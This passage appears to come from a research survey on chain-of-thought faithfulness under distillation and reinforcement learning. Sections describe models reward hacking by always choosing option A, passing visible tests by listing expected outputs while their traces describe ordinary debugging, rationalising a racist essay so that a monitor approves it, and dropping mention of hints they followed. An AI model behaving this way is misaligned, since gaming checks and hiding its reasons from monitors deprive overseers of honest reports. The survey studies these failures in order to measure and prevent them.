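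The result closest to the conjecture's prediction comes from medicine. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited individual steps in traces from a base model and a distilled version of it. On 784 questions that both answered correctly, 22.1 percent of the base model's classifiable steps were wrong, compared with 37.5 percent of the distilled model's. The distilled model was trained on coherent text, so deliberate damage can't explain the difference. Keeping only traces with correct answers wouldn't remove the problem. But the distilled model may have answered from memory, as multiple-choice medical questions often allow, or its answers may have depended on the traces despite their mistakes, as the iGSM results show is possible. Editing the faulty steps would help distinguish these explanations.

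## Training on reasoning written with the answer already known

The writer of a training trace often has the answer before starting. The writer may be a teacher model with an answer key, or the student model itself, given the answer in its prompt. Unlike swapped or scrambled traces, these traces are coherent and reach the correct answer. But the writer chose each step with the answer available, and the student will have to reason without it.

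Suppose the answer key for the ticket problem gives 276. A writer with the key can tell that the booking fee applies to every ticket, because a single fee would make the total 100. It then writes "the fee applies to each ticket, so each one costs 12 dollars" and multiplies by 23. The writer chose this reading because of the key, but the trace doesn't mention the key. A student trained on this trace is given only the question, so it must reach that reading some other way.

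### Explaining a given answer in STaR

A model that trains only on its own correct attempts learns nothing from problems it always fails. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, got around this with a step they called rationalization. One round of their method works like this:

1. The model attempts every training question after reading a few worked examples, and the researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer.
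2. For each question the model got wrong, they mark the right answer in the prompt and ask for the reasoning again.
3. If the new reasoning ends at the right answer, they delete the mark and add the trace to the training set, as if the model had found it unaided.
4. They fine-tune the original model on both kinds of trace and use the result in the next round.

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 68.8 percent on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA without rationalization and 72.5 percent with it, although rationalized traces covered only 8.5 percent of the training questions. On two-digit addition, one round with rationalization raised accuracy from under 1 percent to 32 percent.

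In the addition task, the trace works through the columns and carries, and a wrong line nearly always leads to a wrong total. Knowing the total helps the writer get the lines right, but a student that can't see the total can still work out each line from the two numbers. In CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the trace can contain almost no reasoning. When one question asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, and chose "increased knowledge".

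In one variant, the researchers left some marked answers in the training prompts so that the model wouldn't lose the ability to explain them. When asked where Billy might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model reasoned that he would be at the airport, but answered "train station". Zelikman and colleagues think the model had learned that the marked answer was always right. Its answer clearly didn't depend on its stated reasoning, but this required a visible answer to copy, and the standard method removes the mark before training.

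### Reconstructing reasoning from published answers

Some companies show users only a model's answer and a short summary of its reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, showed that others can still train on the model's outputs. Their method, trace inversion, starts with a weaker model whose reasoning traces are public. They summarise those traces and train an "inversion model" to reconstruct each full trace from the question, summary and answer. They then apply the inversion model to the stronger model's answers and summaries, and fine-tune a student on the results.

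Knowing the answer need not change the reasoning at all. If a model writes trace *c* for question *x* with probability *p*(*c* | *x*), Bayes' rule gives the distribution of traces among its attempts that end in answer *a*:

$$p(c \mid x, a) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, c)}{p(a \mid x)}$$

Selection produces this same distribution by discarding attempts that don't end in *a*. A perfect inversion model would sample from it directly, so its traces would look just like ordinary successful attempts. This breaks down if the model never reaches *a*, because *p*(*a* | *x*) is then zero and there are no successful attempts to resemble. Developers are most likely to reveal the answer on these problems.

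Merely asking a model to use a known answer doesn't get close to this ideal. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem ten times. When every attempt failed, they gave it a reference solution and told it to solve the problem "in your own way". Its new solutions were almost as improbable under the model as the reference solutions to the same problems, with average log-probabilities of −259 and −281. On problems it had solved unaided, its own solutions averaged −83 and the references −184. The rewritten solutions still made better training data than the references, raising average accuracy from 36.6 to 38.4 percent on five mathematics tests.

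Training a writer on real traces seems to work better. Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model as the source of public traces and DeepSeek-R1 as the target. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on the inverted traces scored 36.3 percent on JEEBench, a test drawn from Indian engineering entrance exams, compared with 19.7 percent when trained on the distilled model's own traces and 43.7 percent when trained on R1's real ones. When the inversion model learned from R1 itself, the student sometimes did better with inverted traces than with the originals, though always by less than three points. Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to the inverted traces' lack of dead ends.

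*TraceForge* tries to make reconstructed traces indistinguishable from those of the student's model family. Its generator learns from 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max to reconstruct the removed reasoning from the conversation and its answer. A second model, the critic, learns to tell real traces from generated ones, and the two train against each other for five rounds. A separate judge then estimated the probability that each trace was genuine, which averaged 0.68 for generated traces and 0.66 for real ones. Traces that the critic had picked as the best of four averaged 0.82, higher than real traces, so the judge must be giving higher scores to typical-looking text.

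The student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained on 5,000 coding examples with answers from Claude Fable 5. Replacing Fable 5's own reasoning with generated reasoning raised the student's scores on two programming tests, from 64.6 to 68.3 percent on HumanEval+ and from 52.4 to 59.5 percent on MBPP+. Each result comes from a single run, and the HumanEval+ score of the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning varied between 33.5 and 66.5 percent during training. The MBPP+ gain is more convincing because it held at every checkpoint.

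When the answers came from GPT-6.1-Sol instead, the student scored 59.2 and 60.1 percent on the two tests after training on *TraceForge*'s traces, but only 3.7 and 6.6 percent after training on traces from trace inversion. Both methods were given the same answers, so knowing the answer can't by itself explain how good or bad a trace is for training. The inverted traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it.

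### Reasoning from a policy the student won't see

The hidden information can also be a document. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason about safety. Developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the prompt and had a reasoning model respond to a user's request. They kept responses that scored well with a reward model that also had the policy, deleted the policy from the prompts, and used the edited prompts and the responses for SFT. They then ran reinforcement learning with the same reward model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version in which a stronger model writes the traces for the student.

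In this case the trace does name what shaped the answer, since it refers to the policy and applies it. However, the student has to recall the policy from memory. At the start of training it is learning to cite a text it has never seen, which is the situation Schulman warned about. With enough examples it may learn the policy well enough to consult it, or it could learn to recognise harmful requests directly and add a reference to the policy afterwards. Safety tests can't distinguish these outcomes, because the student would refuse the same requests either way.

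### SCOTT and the reasoning shortcut

None of these projects tested whether the student relies on the reasoning it writes. The work on STaR, trace inversion and retelling measured accuracy, and the STaR work also included a small survey of readers' preferences. *TraceForge* measured accuracy and how authentic the reasoning seemed, and OpenAI reported safety results.

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did measure faithfulness, and it gives two reasons why a student model might ignore its reasoning, or "rationale". First, the teacher's rationale may not support the answer. Of 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for yes-or-no questions, 42 added nothing to the question and 37 didn't justify the answer. Second, the student may take a reasoning shortcut, because questions in these datasets often contain patterns that give away the answer. The student can then learn to predict the answer from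 the question and to write the rationale as a separate task.

Their teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, saw each question with its correct answer. To get more relevant rationales, they favoured tokens that became more likely because of that answer. For each possible token *t*, they added this bonus to its ordinary log-probability:

$$G(t) = \log \frac{P(t \mid x, a^{*}, c_{<t})}{P(t \mid x, a', c_{<t})}$$

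Here *a*\* is the correct answer and *a*′ is a wrong answer or a blank. For a question about whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher wrote without the bonus that the back is not a fruit. With the bonus, it wrote that someone with back pain would not be able to pick strawberries, because the spine supports the body. Human raters judged that 48 percent of the ordinary rationales supported their answers, compared with 63 percent of those written with the bonus when *a*′ was a wrong answer.

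To block the shortcut, Wang and colleagues also asked the teacher to justify a wrong answer. They gave the student this counterfactual rationale, *c*′, and trained it to produce the wrong answer that followed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(a'_t \mid x, c', a'_{<t})$$

This is the answer part of the ordinary SFT loss, except that the question no longer predicts the answer, so the student has to use the rationale to answer correctly. A label marked each example's type for the student.

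The students were 3-billion-parameter T5 models, tested on four question-answering datasets. The main faithfulness score measured how much better a second model predicted the student's answers when it could read the rationale. Better teacher rationales generally raised this score, and counterfactual training raised it further, with little change in accuracy. Like other simulation tests, this one can give a high score to a rationale that the student never used to reach its answer.

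In a second, more direct test, the researchers replaced half of the tokens in each student's rationale and let it answer again. On CommonsenseQA, the student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points of accuracy, so it was mostly ignoring its rationales. Students trained on better teacher rationales lost more, and counterfactual training made the drop larger still. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, as expected if they could answer more questions without using their rationales.

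These results support the idea that students learn to ignore reasoning they don't need. They don't suggest that knowing the answer makes a writer's traces harmful. The bonus tied the teacher's rationales more closely to the known answer, and the students relied on them more. Wang and colleagues didn't train a student on its own selected rationales, so the experiment can't show whether that would make the student more faithful than training on a teacher's rationales.

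Later researchers also used deliberately wrong reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) built sets of counterfactual and irrelevant reasoning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) trained student models to answer from correct rationales and to fix wrong ones.

In *JPO* (2026), a teacher that saw both the case and the real judgment wrote explanations to train a student to predict criminal judgments. Its early explanations started from the judgment and worked backwards. Prompting the teacher to reason forwards produced a student that predicted sentences better and responded better when legal experts changed one decisive fact in a case, such as the quantity of drugs. But the experts edited the case, not the student's reasoning, so a student that ignored its reasoning could still have passed.

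### Does backward writing teach backward reasoning?

The student can't reason backwards from an answer it doesn't have. By Gao's argument about imitation, it might instead guess the answer and then justify the guess. The guess would often be wrong on hard questions but usually right on easy ones, where the trace could play no part in producing the answer. The student doesn't need to guess where it can work out the next step from the text so far, as in column addition, and there it can come to compute the answer by writing the trace.

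In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing a model the answer before it writes reasoning for use as training data. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems, first from the problem alone and then after being given the answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

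| Test | Writer didn't see the answer | Writer saw the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MATH-500, level 4 of 5 | 95.6% | 74.2% |
| MATH-500, all levels | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The original model scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500, so training on traces written without the answer did no harm. Scores on multiple-choice tests did not drop either. Shortening the traces written without the answer to the length of the others made no difference, which rules out length as the cause.

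Part of the backward style did carry over. The student trained with visible answers stated its final answer in the first fifth of its trace 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for the other student and 38.7 percent for the original model. An early match can be a coincidence, particularly when the answer is a small number, but that should affect all three models. Training only on traces that stated the answer early also gave worse results, scoring 64.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 86.2 percent for training on the rest.

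The accuracy pattern fits a student that guesses first, but guessing can't fully explain the results. The student still solved 44.4 percent of the AIME problems, which an 8-billion-parameter model could hardly do without working them out in writing. It also wrote longer traces than the other student and failed to finish 7.4 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the other student. It seems more likely that the student became worse at searching for an answer than that it stopped searching. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and the position of the answer but didn't edit the traces, so we don't know whether the student's answers to the easy problems, where accuracy was unchanged, depended less on its written reasoning.

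Most of the harm came from the request to justify the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the writer to derive it first, the drop in MATH-500 score shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two more neutral instructions reduced it to about one point.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that telling the writer to hide the answer can backfire. They measured how much the answer reduced the writer's uncertainty about each token of a trace of length *m*:

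$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big[H(\cdot \mid x, c_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid x, a, c_{<t})\Big]$$

where *H* is the entropy of the next-token prediction. An instruction not to reveal the answer until the end removed answer words from the trace but increased this quantity. The researchers suggest that a writer has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. Having the writer first make an outline without specific values worked better, and students trained on a refined version of the method scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on traces with hidden answers.

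This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' success with a similar instruction, but the difference in tasks may explain it. A mathematics answer is usually one number, which a writer can leave until the end, whereas Peng and colleagues used chat requests with long answers. Peng and colleagues' measure also describes the writer, and they tested the students only on task performance.

A teacher can rely on an answer without its student doing the same. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), teachers shown a wrong answer followed it 59.1 percent of the time, about 46 points above chance. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examined hard problems that a teacher solved only when shown a solution, and judged just 45.7 percent of the teacher's new solutions to be self-contained. But *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that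 the share of student traces that leaked the hidden information did not increase over training.

The best evidence that backward-written traces can become useful computation comes from poker. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, used game-playing programs that choose good moves but give no reasons. Their student, Qwen3-8B, saw a situation and a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and wrote eight explanations. They scored each one by how much it raised the student's own probability of the expert's move:

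$$\Delta = \log p(a \mid x, c) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

*LeAct* trained its student on the two best explanations, provided these beat the student's unaided reasoning. A student trained on moves alone could memorise what to do in the smallest game, which has about 4,000 possible situations, but not in larger games. In one test with card ranks that never appeared in training, the KL divergence from the expert's strategy (lower is better) was 0.72 for *LeAct*'s student, 2.11 for the student trained without traces, and 2.07 for one trained on its own selected forward reasoning. In a separate experiment, choosing explanations at random gave worse results than choosing them by Δ.

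Memorised moves wouldn't help much with unfamiliar cards, so the student probably learned something useful from the explanations. But an explanation can also score well on Δ just by stating the move. Yang and colleagues found that explanations without the expert's exact probabilities scored higher on average, but an explanation can state the move as "mostly fold" without giving a number. Editing the trained student's traces would help show whether it guesses a move and then justifies it. If it does, changing the early verdict should change its play, while changing the reasons should have little effect.

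## Evidence on selecting a model's own reasoning

A model trained on a selection of its own attempts doesn't have to imitate steps by a writer who already had the answer. Selection only changes how often the model writes the kinds of reasoning it already produces, which could make its reasoning more or less faithful.

### What a test of the answer selects for

Suppose that on a hard problem a model uses its reasoning trace to reach the answer in half of its attempts. In the other half, it guesses from the prompt and writes a trace that it ignores. If the attempts that use the trace are right 60 percent of the time and the guesses 10 percent, then 86 percent of the correct attempts use the trace, and a model trained on those will use its trace more often. On an easy problem where both kinds of attempt are right 95 percent of the time, half of the correct attempts use the trace, the same share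 as before selection.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves something similar for individual steps, in a simplified model where each step is a choice among a fixed set of skills. RLVR reinforces a step only to the extent that it raises the chance of passing the final check. If correct steps have a consistent advantage, training finds the right chain. Otherwise it can settle on a wrong one, and the outcome can depend on how good the model was before training.

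Disclosure follows the same rule. Let *s* be the share of traces that mention a cue, *a* the pass rate of those traces, and *b* the pass rate of the silent ones. After one round of selection the new share *s*′ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If half the traces mention the cue, and they pass 40 percent of the time against 60 percent for silent ones, the share that mention it falls to 40 percent after one round and 31 percent after two. After ten rounds it is below 2 percent. With equal pass rates it doesn't move. (This assumes that the model exactly reproduces the mixture it trained on and that the pass rates stay constant, so real training will only roughly follow it.)

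Selection can make a model mention a cue less often even if the model has no tendency to hide things, and the cue may influence the attempts that don't mention it just as much. The pass rates could differ because traces that discuss a misleading cue are more likely to follow it and fail. If the cue is reliable, traces that mention it might pass more often, and selection would then increase disclosure. But researchers usually plant their cues after training, so any effect on whether the model mentions them has to come from habits it learned on other problems.

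### Gains in monitorability

The best evidence that such habits can improve comes from Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They started with Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, both already trained on long traces. They ran 800 steps of GRPO on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture, rewarding only correct answers and the right format.

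The disclosure test used questions with added hints. Another model, the monitor, read the traces for signs that the hint had affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor catches times the share of unaffected answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 75 percent scores 0.60. One that flags traces at random scores at most 0.25 on average.

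The table gives the gains in this score, averaged over both models and over tests of science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

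The early figures are probably too high. Each is the best result in the first 300 steps, so random variation alone would make it positive, and the later gains are measured from that peak.

The benefit of instruction-following data is more convincing because it also appeared when that data came last. Qwen3-4B's peak score was 0.639 when 600 steps of instruction following were added after all the other training, and 0.542 without them. For the distilled model, the peak scores were 0.566 and 0.420. The extra training may account for some of the gain. But a trace that restates the user's constraints is probably more likely to satisfy them, so selection would favour traces that mention details of the prompt, and the model could learn to mention hints as well.

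The gains weren't universal. Training on science lowered Qwen3-4B's score slightly on science questions and substantially on code. The distilled model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems but only 0.21 after training on hard ones, which is no better than random flagging could achieve. Allowing longer traces during training also reduced the score, from 0.36 to 0.29. Better task performance didn't reliably go with better monitorability.

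It's also unclear whether the models came to depend more on their traces. Monitorability rose as outputs became less varied and as both trace and answer attended more to the prompt, while the answer's attention to the trace tended to fall. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which the answer comes from the prompt and the trace merely looks faithful. But attention is weak evidence of causation, and they got more encouraging results from a more direct test, in which they swapped the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the results closely tracked the monitorability score on most tasks. For the distilled model, they tracked it closely in mathematics but less reliably elsewhere.

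### When the answer doesn't need the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured dependence before and after RLVR on 40 puzzles and other reasoning tasks. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, which could follow instructions but had no earlier training in writing traces before answers. They cut each trace short at every token and asked how far the probability of the model's answer differed from its probability after the full trace:

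$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k,\, p_T\big)$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. A CIR (causal importance of reasoning) of zero means the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A second measure, whether another model could recover the answer from the trace without seeing the question, fell on 17 tasks.

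The researchers then trained the model on the same tasks with no reasoning trace. Where both measures had ended low, answering directly was about 5 points more accurate on average than reasoning first. Where either had ended high, reasoning first was 18 points better. This is expected from the arithmetic, since selection can strengthen dependence only where using the trace earns more reward.

Their next experiment is directly relevant to the conjecture. They took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write explanations of the solutions, as if teaching a student. They trained the model on up to 512 of these explanations, then ran RLVR as before. CIR ended at about 0.4 with 64 or 512 explanations, compared with about 0.05 without any. Accuracy was also much higher than the roughly 30 percent reached without them.

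So on these tasks, a little SFT on another model's reasoning made answers depend more on the trace. This is probably because the model had rarely written useful steps before, and selection can't reinforce an approach that the model never tries. The other model's traces likely supplied useful steps, and RLVR then favoured the attempts that used them. The rival account's explanation, that SFT taught the model to read its answer from the trace, probably doesn't apply here, because this SFT left out the answers.

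A trace can also become more useful while the model relies on it less. Li, Zhu and colleagues (*Of Chains and Gains*, 2026) trained vision-language models to rate picture quality. The reward depended either on how close each score was to human ratings or on whether the model ranked pictures in the right order. They then replaced each trace with one written for a different picture, or with meaningless filler. The figures in the table are correlations with human ratings, and the last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

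| Model | Own trace | Another picture's trace | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.651 |
| 7B, rewarded for scores | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.893 |
| 7B, rewarded for ranking | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.930 |
| 32B, before training | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.593 |
| 32B, rewarded for scores | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.806 |

Training for ranking took the 7-billion-parameter model from following the wrong trace almost completely to almost ignoring it. The larger model remained much easier to mislead.

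The filler column complicates this. Even before training, both models did slightly better with filler than with their own traces, so they never needed the trace to rate a picture. Training removed their tendency to follow a wrong trace. The traces did improve, though. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model used traces from the ranking model, its correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.861. Those traces made almost no difference to the ranking model's own ratings.

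### Vestigial reasoning

Reinforcement learning can preserve text like this because GRPO gives an unused sentence in a successful attempt as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

Suppose that early in training a model has to write "23 × 4 = 92" to get the ticket problem right. Attempts with that line pass more often, so the line becomes common. Later, the model learns to compute the total directly from the prompt. The line no longer helps, but it does no harm and still appears in nearly every successful attempt, so the updates don't push the model to drop it. Some researchers call such leftovers *vestigial reasoning*, by analogy with organs that have lost their function. A phrase that appeared by chance in a few successful attempts could spread in the same way without ever having been useful.

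A model's answer does not depend on a vestigial trace, but the trace may still contain information. If the model once needed the trace, the text can record considerations that used to determine its answers and perhaps still do. But the reward does nothing to keep that record accurate. On some of Yu and colleagues' tasks, such as applying a series of operations to a matrix, accuracy improved while the traces degraded into vague plans. A trace that has no effect on the reward can persist or decay. A length penalty would remove some of the unused text, but it would also push the model to compress the useful steps, which could make them harder to read.

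The picture-rating traces fit only part of this account. They stayed informative even though they weren't needed, but the filler results suggest that they had no function earlier either. Selection probably improved them because accurate descriptions tended to accompany accurate ratings.

### Traces that contradict their answers

If a trace concludes "B" and the model answers "C", the answer can't simply have come from the trace's conclusion. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked such contradictions while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on questions about counting and spatial relations. A judge model compared each trace's conclusion with the answer. Accuracy rose during training, but the share of responses with a correct trace that matched the answer generally fell.

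The researchers tried adding geometry problems, where written reasoning ought to matter more, and examples with misleading captions, but neither stopped the drift. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes by more than between datasets, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Although a contradiction between the trace and the answer is good evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the trace, agreement is weak evidence that it does, because the model could have taken both the trace's conclusion and its answer from the image.

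These questions may not need much reasoning. Five released models trained from the same base mostly did about as well with an empty trace as with their own. One of them, SpaceR, scored 54.4 percent on multi-step spatial questions with its usual trace and 60.5 percent with an empty one. Proprietary models from OpenAI and Google were more consistent, so the problem isn't inevitable. Their training isn't public, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

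A more artificial experiment produced larger contradictions. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The reward was correct on every example, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. The researchers then tested the models with the correct answers in random positions.

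Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the right number but chose A. By a judge model's count, its reasoning supported the correct answer while it selected the wrong option on 66 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent after the same training with shuffled options. A check of only the last number in the trace put these rates at 19 percent and zero. The 14-billion-parameter version showed this mismatch on only 5 percent of the questions by the judge's count.

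The early training stages may have made the problem worse. The models first practised giving only a letter, then answering before reasoning, and then reasoning before answering. But the models trained with shuffled options went through the same stages without learning to ignore their reasoning, so the order of the stages can't be the whole explanation. After 200 more steps with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-3B's rate fell to about 1 percent, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's was still 25 percent.

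### Borrowed and selected traces on opinion questions

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, compared imitation and selection on the same data, which few experiments do. Llama 3 8B had to predict either whether a given value supports or opposes an action (the Value Kaleidoscope dataset) or how a demographic group answered a survey (OpinionQA). To check each reasoning trace, the researchers gave it to another model with the question but without the value or group. The trace passed if that model chose the same answer as Llama.

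| Training | Value Kaleidoscope: traces that pass | Accuracy | OpinionQA: traces that pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 62.4% | 79.1% | 53.5% |
| SFT on human-written traces | 82.2% | 78.7% | – | – |
| SFT on traces from GPT-4.1 Mini | 89.6% | 76.9% | 94.6% | 65.8% |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 81.1% | 70.3% | 72.3% |

RLVR gave the most accurate answers, but its traces passed far less often than those of the model that imitated GPT-4.1 Mini. RLVR did not change the pass rate on Value Kaleidoscope and lowered it by about nine points on OpinionQA.

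The researchers argue that the RLVR traces only seem less faithful. On Value Kaleidoscope, the checking model chose "neither supports nor opposes" for 58.6 percent of the failed traces. The researchers read 20 of the failures themselves, and all 20 contained phrases such as "on the other hand". A trace that weighs several views can leave a reader unsure which one the model will choose.

That is a reasonable defence of the traces as thinking, but a weaker defence of them as disclosure. If a trace gives both sides and the model then answers "supports", something not written in the trace decided the answer. The high scores for imitation also need careful interpretation. When GPT-4.1 Mini got a question wrong, the researchers had it write a rationale for the right answer, as in STaR. Such text naturally points to one answer, whether or not a student trained to write it also uses it. The test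 therefore shows that the borrowed traces were clearer, but not that the model depended on them more.

### Motivated reasoning

Training can also give a model a preference that it later defends with bad arguments. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B for ten rounds. In each round, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt and trained the model towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. They rewarded compliance with harmful requests in one setting, and a preference for risk, safety, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs in four others. They then tested each model with written principles that required the opposite.

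As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to fit what they had learned to do. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. A judge model rated how strained the reasoning was on a five-point scale, and its ratings were within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 examples.

The traces sometimes misled a monitor, which was a copy of the original Llama model. It correctly flagged some responses when it read only the answer but approved them when it also read the reasoning. The number of such cases grew during training. A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 responses.

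The main prompt may have encouraged rationalisation, because it had the model give its preferred answer before working through the principles. A stricter prompt without that instruction increased compliance, but strained reasoning still usually became more common. The experiment covered one small model, with one run per setting, on tasks that don't require a reasoning trace.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness, since a model could reach its answer through the argument it wrote, however bad that argument is. The answer would then still depend on the written reasoning, but that reasoning might not disclose why the model made its choice. If training gave the model a preference for immediate payoffs, and the trace cites a principle of helpfulness instead, the trace omits the main reason for the choice. The model never saw the principles during training, so the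 reward selected the conclusion but can't have selected these particular excuses, which the model produced later.

### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the look of the trace

In the experiments so far, the reward depended on the answer, apart from format requirements. Rewarding how the trace reads puts direct pressure on whether it mentions a cue. If a grader marks down traces that mention a cue, those traces could pass 40 percent of the time and traces that omit it 60 percent, even when the answers are equally good. Howe and Carroll note that penalising undesirable reasoning in a trace can teach a model to hide that reasoning rather than stop using it.

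Rewards for desirable features can fail too. Zhao and colleagues gave credit only when the answer was right and the trace supported it, which made traces more consistent. But when they combined this with training on correct and misleading captions, the model learned to follow the helpful captions instead of judging which ones to trust. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that adding a reward for dependence on the trace didn't measurably improve faithfulness, possibly because a model can earn such a reward by relying on the presence of a trace regardless of its content. Yu and colleagues had more success with a similar reward.

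### Making information pass through the trace

Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed how the model learns from its attempts. They tried four changes to on-policy reinforcement learning, each intended to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer:

- The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt when the software computes the update.
- The *gradient mask* leaves attention as it is but prevents the update from strengthening that direct connection.
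- *CoT Gradient* lets only the positions in the trace change the weights.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a harmful direction, so that the model learns to rely on it less.

CoT Gradient works by rewriting each linear layer of the network as

$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + \big(X \odot (1-m)\big)\,\mathrm{sg}(W) + b$$

where *X* holds the activations, *W* the weights and *b* a constant term. The mask *m* is 1 at positions in the trace and 0 elsewhere, and sg(*W*) has the same value as *W* but blocks learning. The output is therefore unchanged, but an error in the answer can improve the model only by changing what it does while writing the trace.

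In the first experiment, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75 percent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy levelled off near 75 percent. It increasingly followed wrong guesses, and its traces seldom mentioned them. All four changes made the traces mention them much more often, and CoT Gradient also substantially improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

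A mention can be superficial, so the researchers also changed the value of the guess, either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far each change moved the answer probabilities:

$$R = \frac{|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trace}}| - |\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}{|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trace}}| + |\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}$$

*R* is positive when the answer responds more to the trace and negative when it responds more to the prompt. *R* became increasingly negative under ordinary training. It stayed near zero or above with CoT Gradient and the two masks, while FACT improved it less consistently.

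Every version trained on text the model had written itself, with the same reward, but the ordinary version still learned to take the guess straight from the prompt without mentioning it. So training on self-generated text doesn't guarantee that a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning or that the model discloses what it used. Changing the training update can improve both without using reasoning from another source.

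The second experiment gave larger Gemma models faulty programs to repair, along with tests they could see. The models learned to pass those tests by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. After ordinary training, the traces described routine debugging and almost never revealed this. The gradient mask didn't help here. The other three changes often made the list of outputs appear in the trace, but they didn't stop the cheating. In the published examples, the traces still discuss ordinary bugs before giving the list, so a reader can see what the model is about to do but gets a false account of why.

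The last experiment tested whether the benefit extends to cues absent from training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to the test questions. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary reinforcement learning followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. But ordinary training made the model less likely to reveal a hint it had followed, while the model trained with CoT Gradient revealed the hint in about 90 percent of the traces where it followed one.

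## Comparisons of released models and training stages

Most of the experiments so far used small models trained on narrow tasks. Released models are larger and have gone through far more training, so some researchers test those instead, comparing models that learned to reason through RLVR with models that learned from another model's traces.

Released models rarely differ in only one way. DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled students, which appear in most of these studies, differ in size and base model as well as in training method. R1's own training included SFT, and its students learned from about 800,000 of its traces without any reinforcement learning of their own. If R1 looks more faithful than a student, any of these differences could be the reason.

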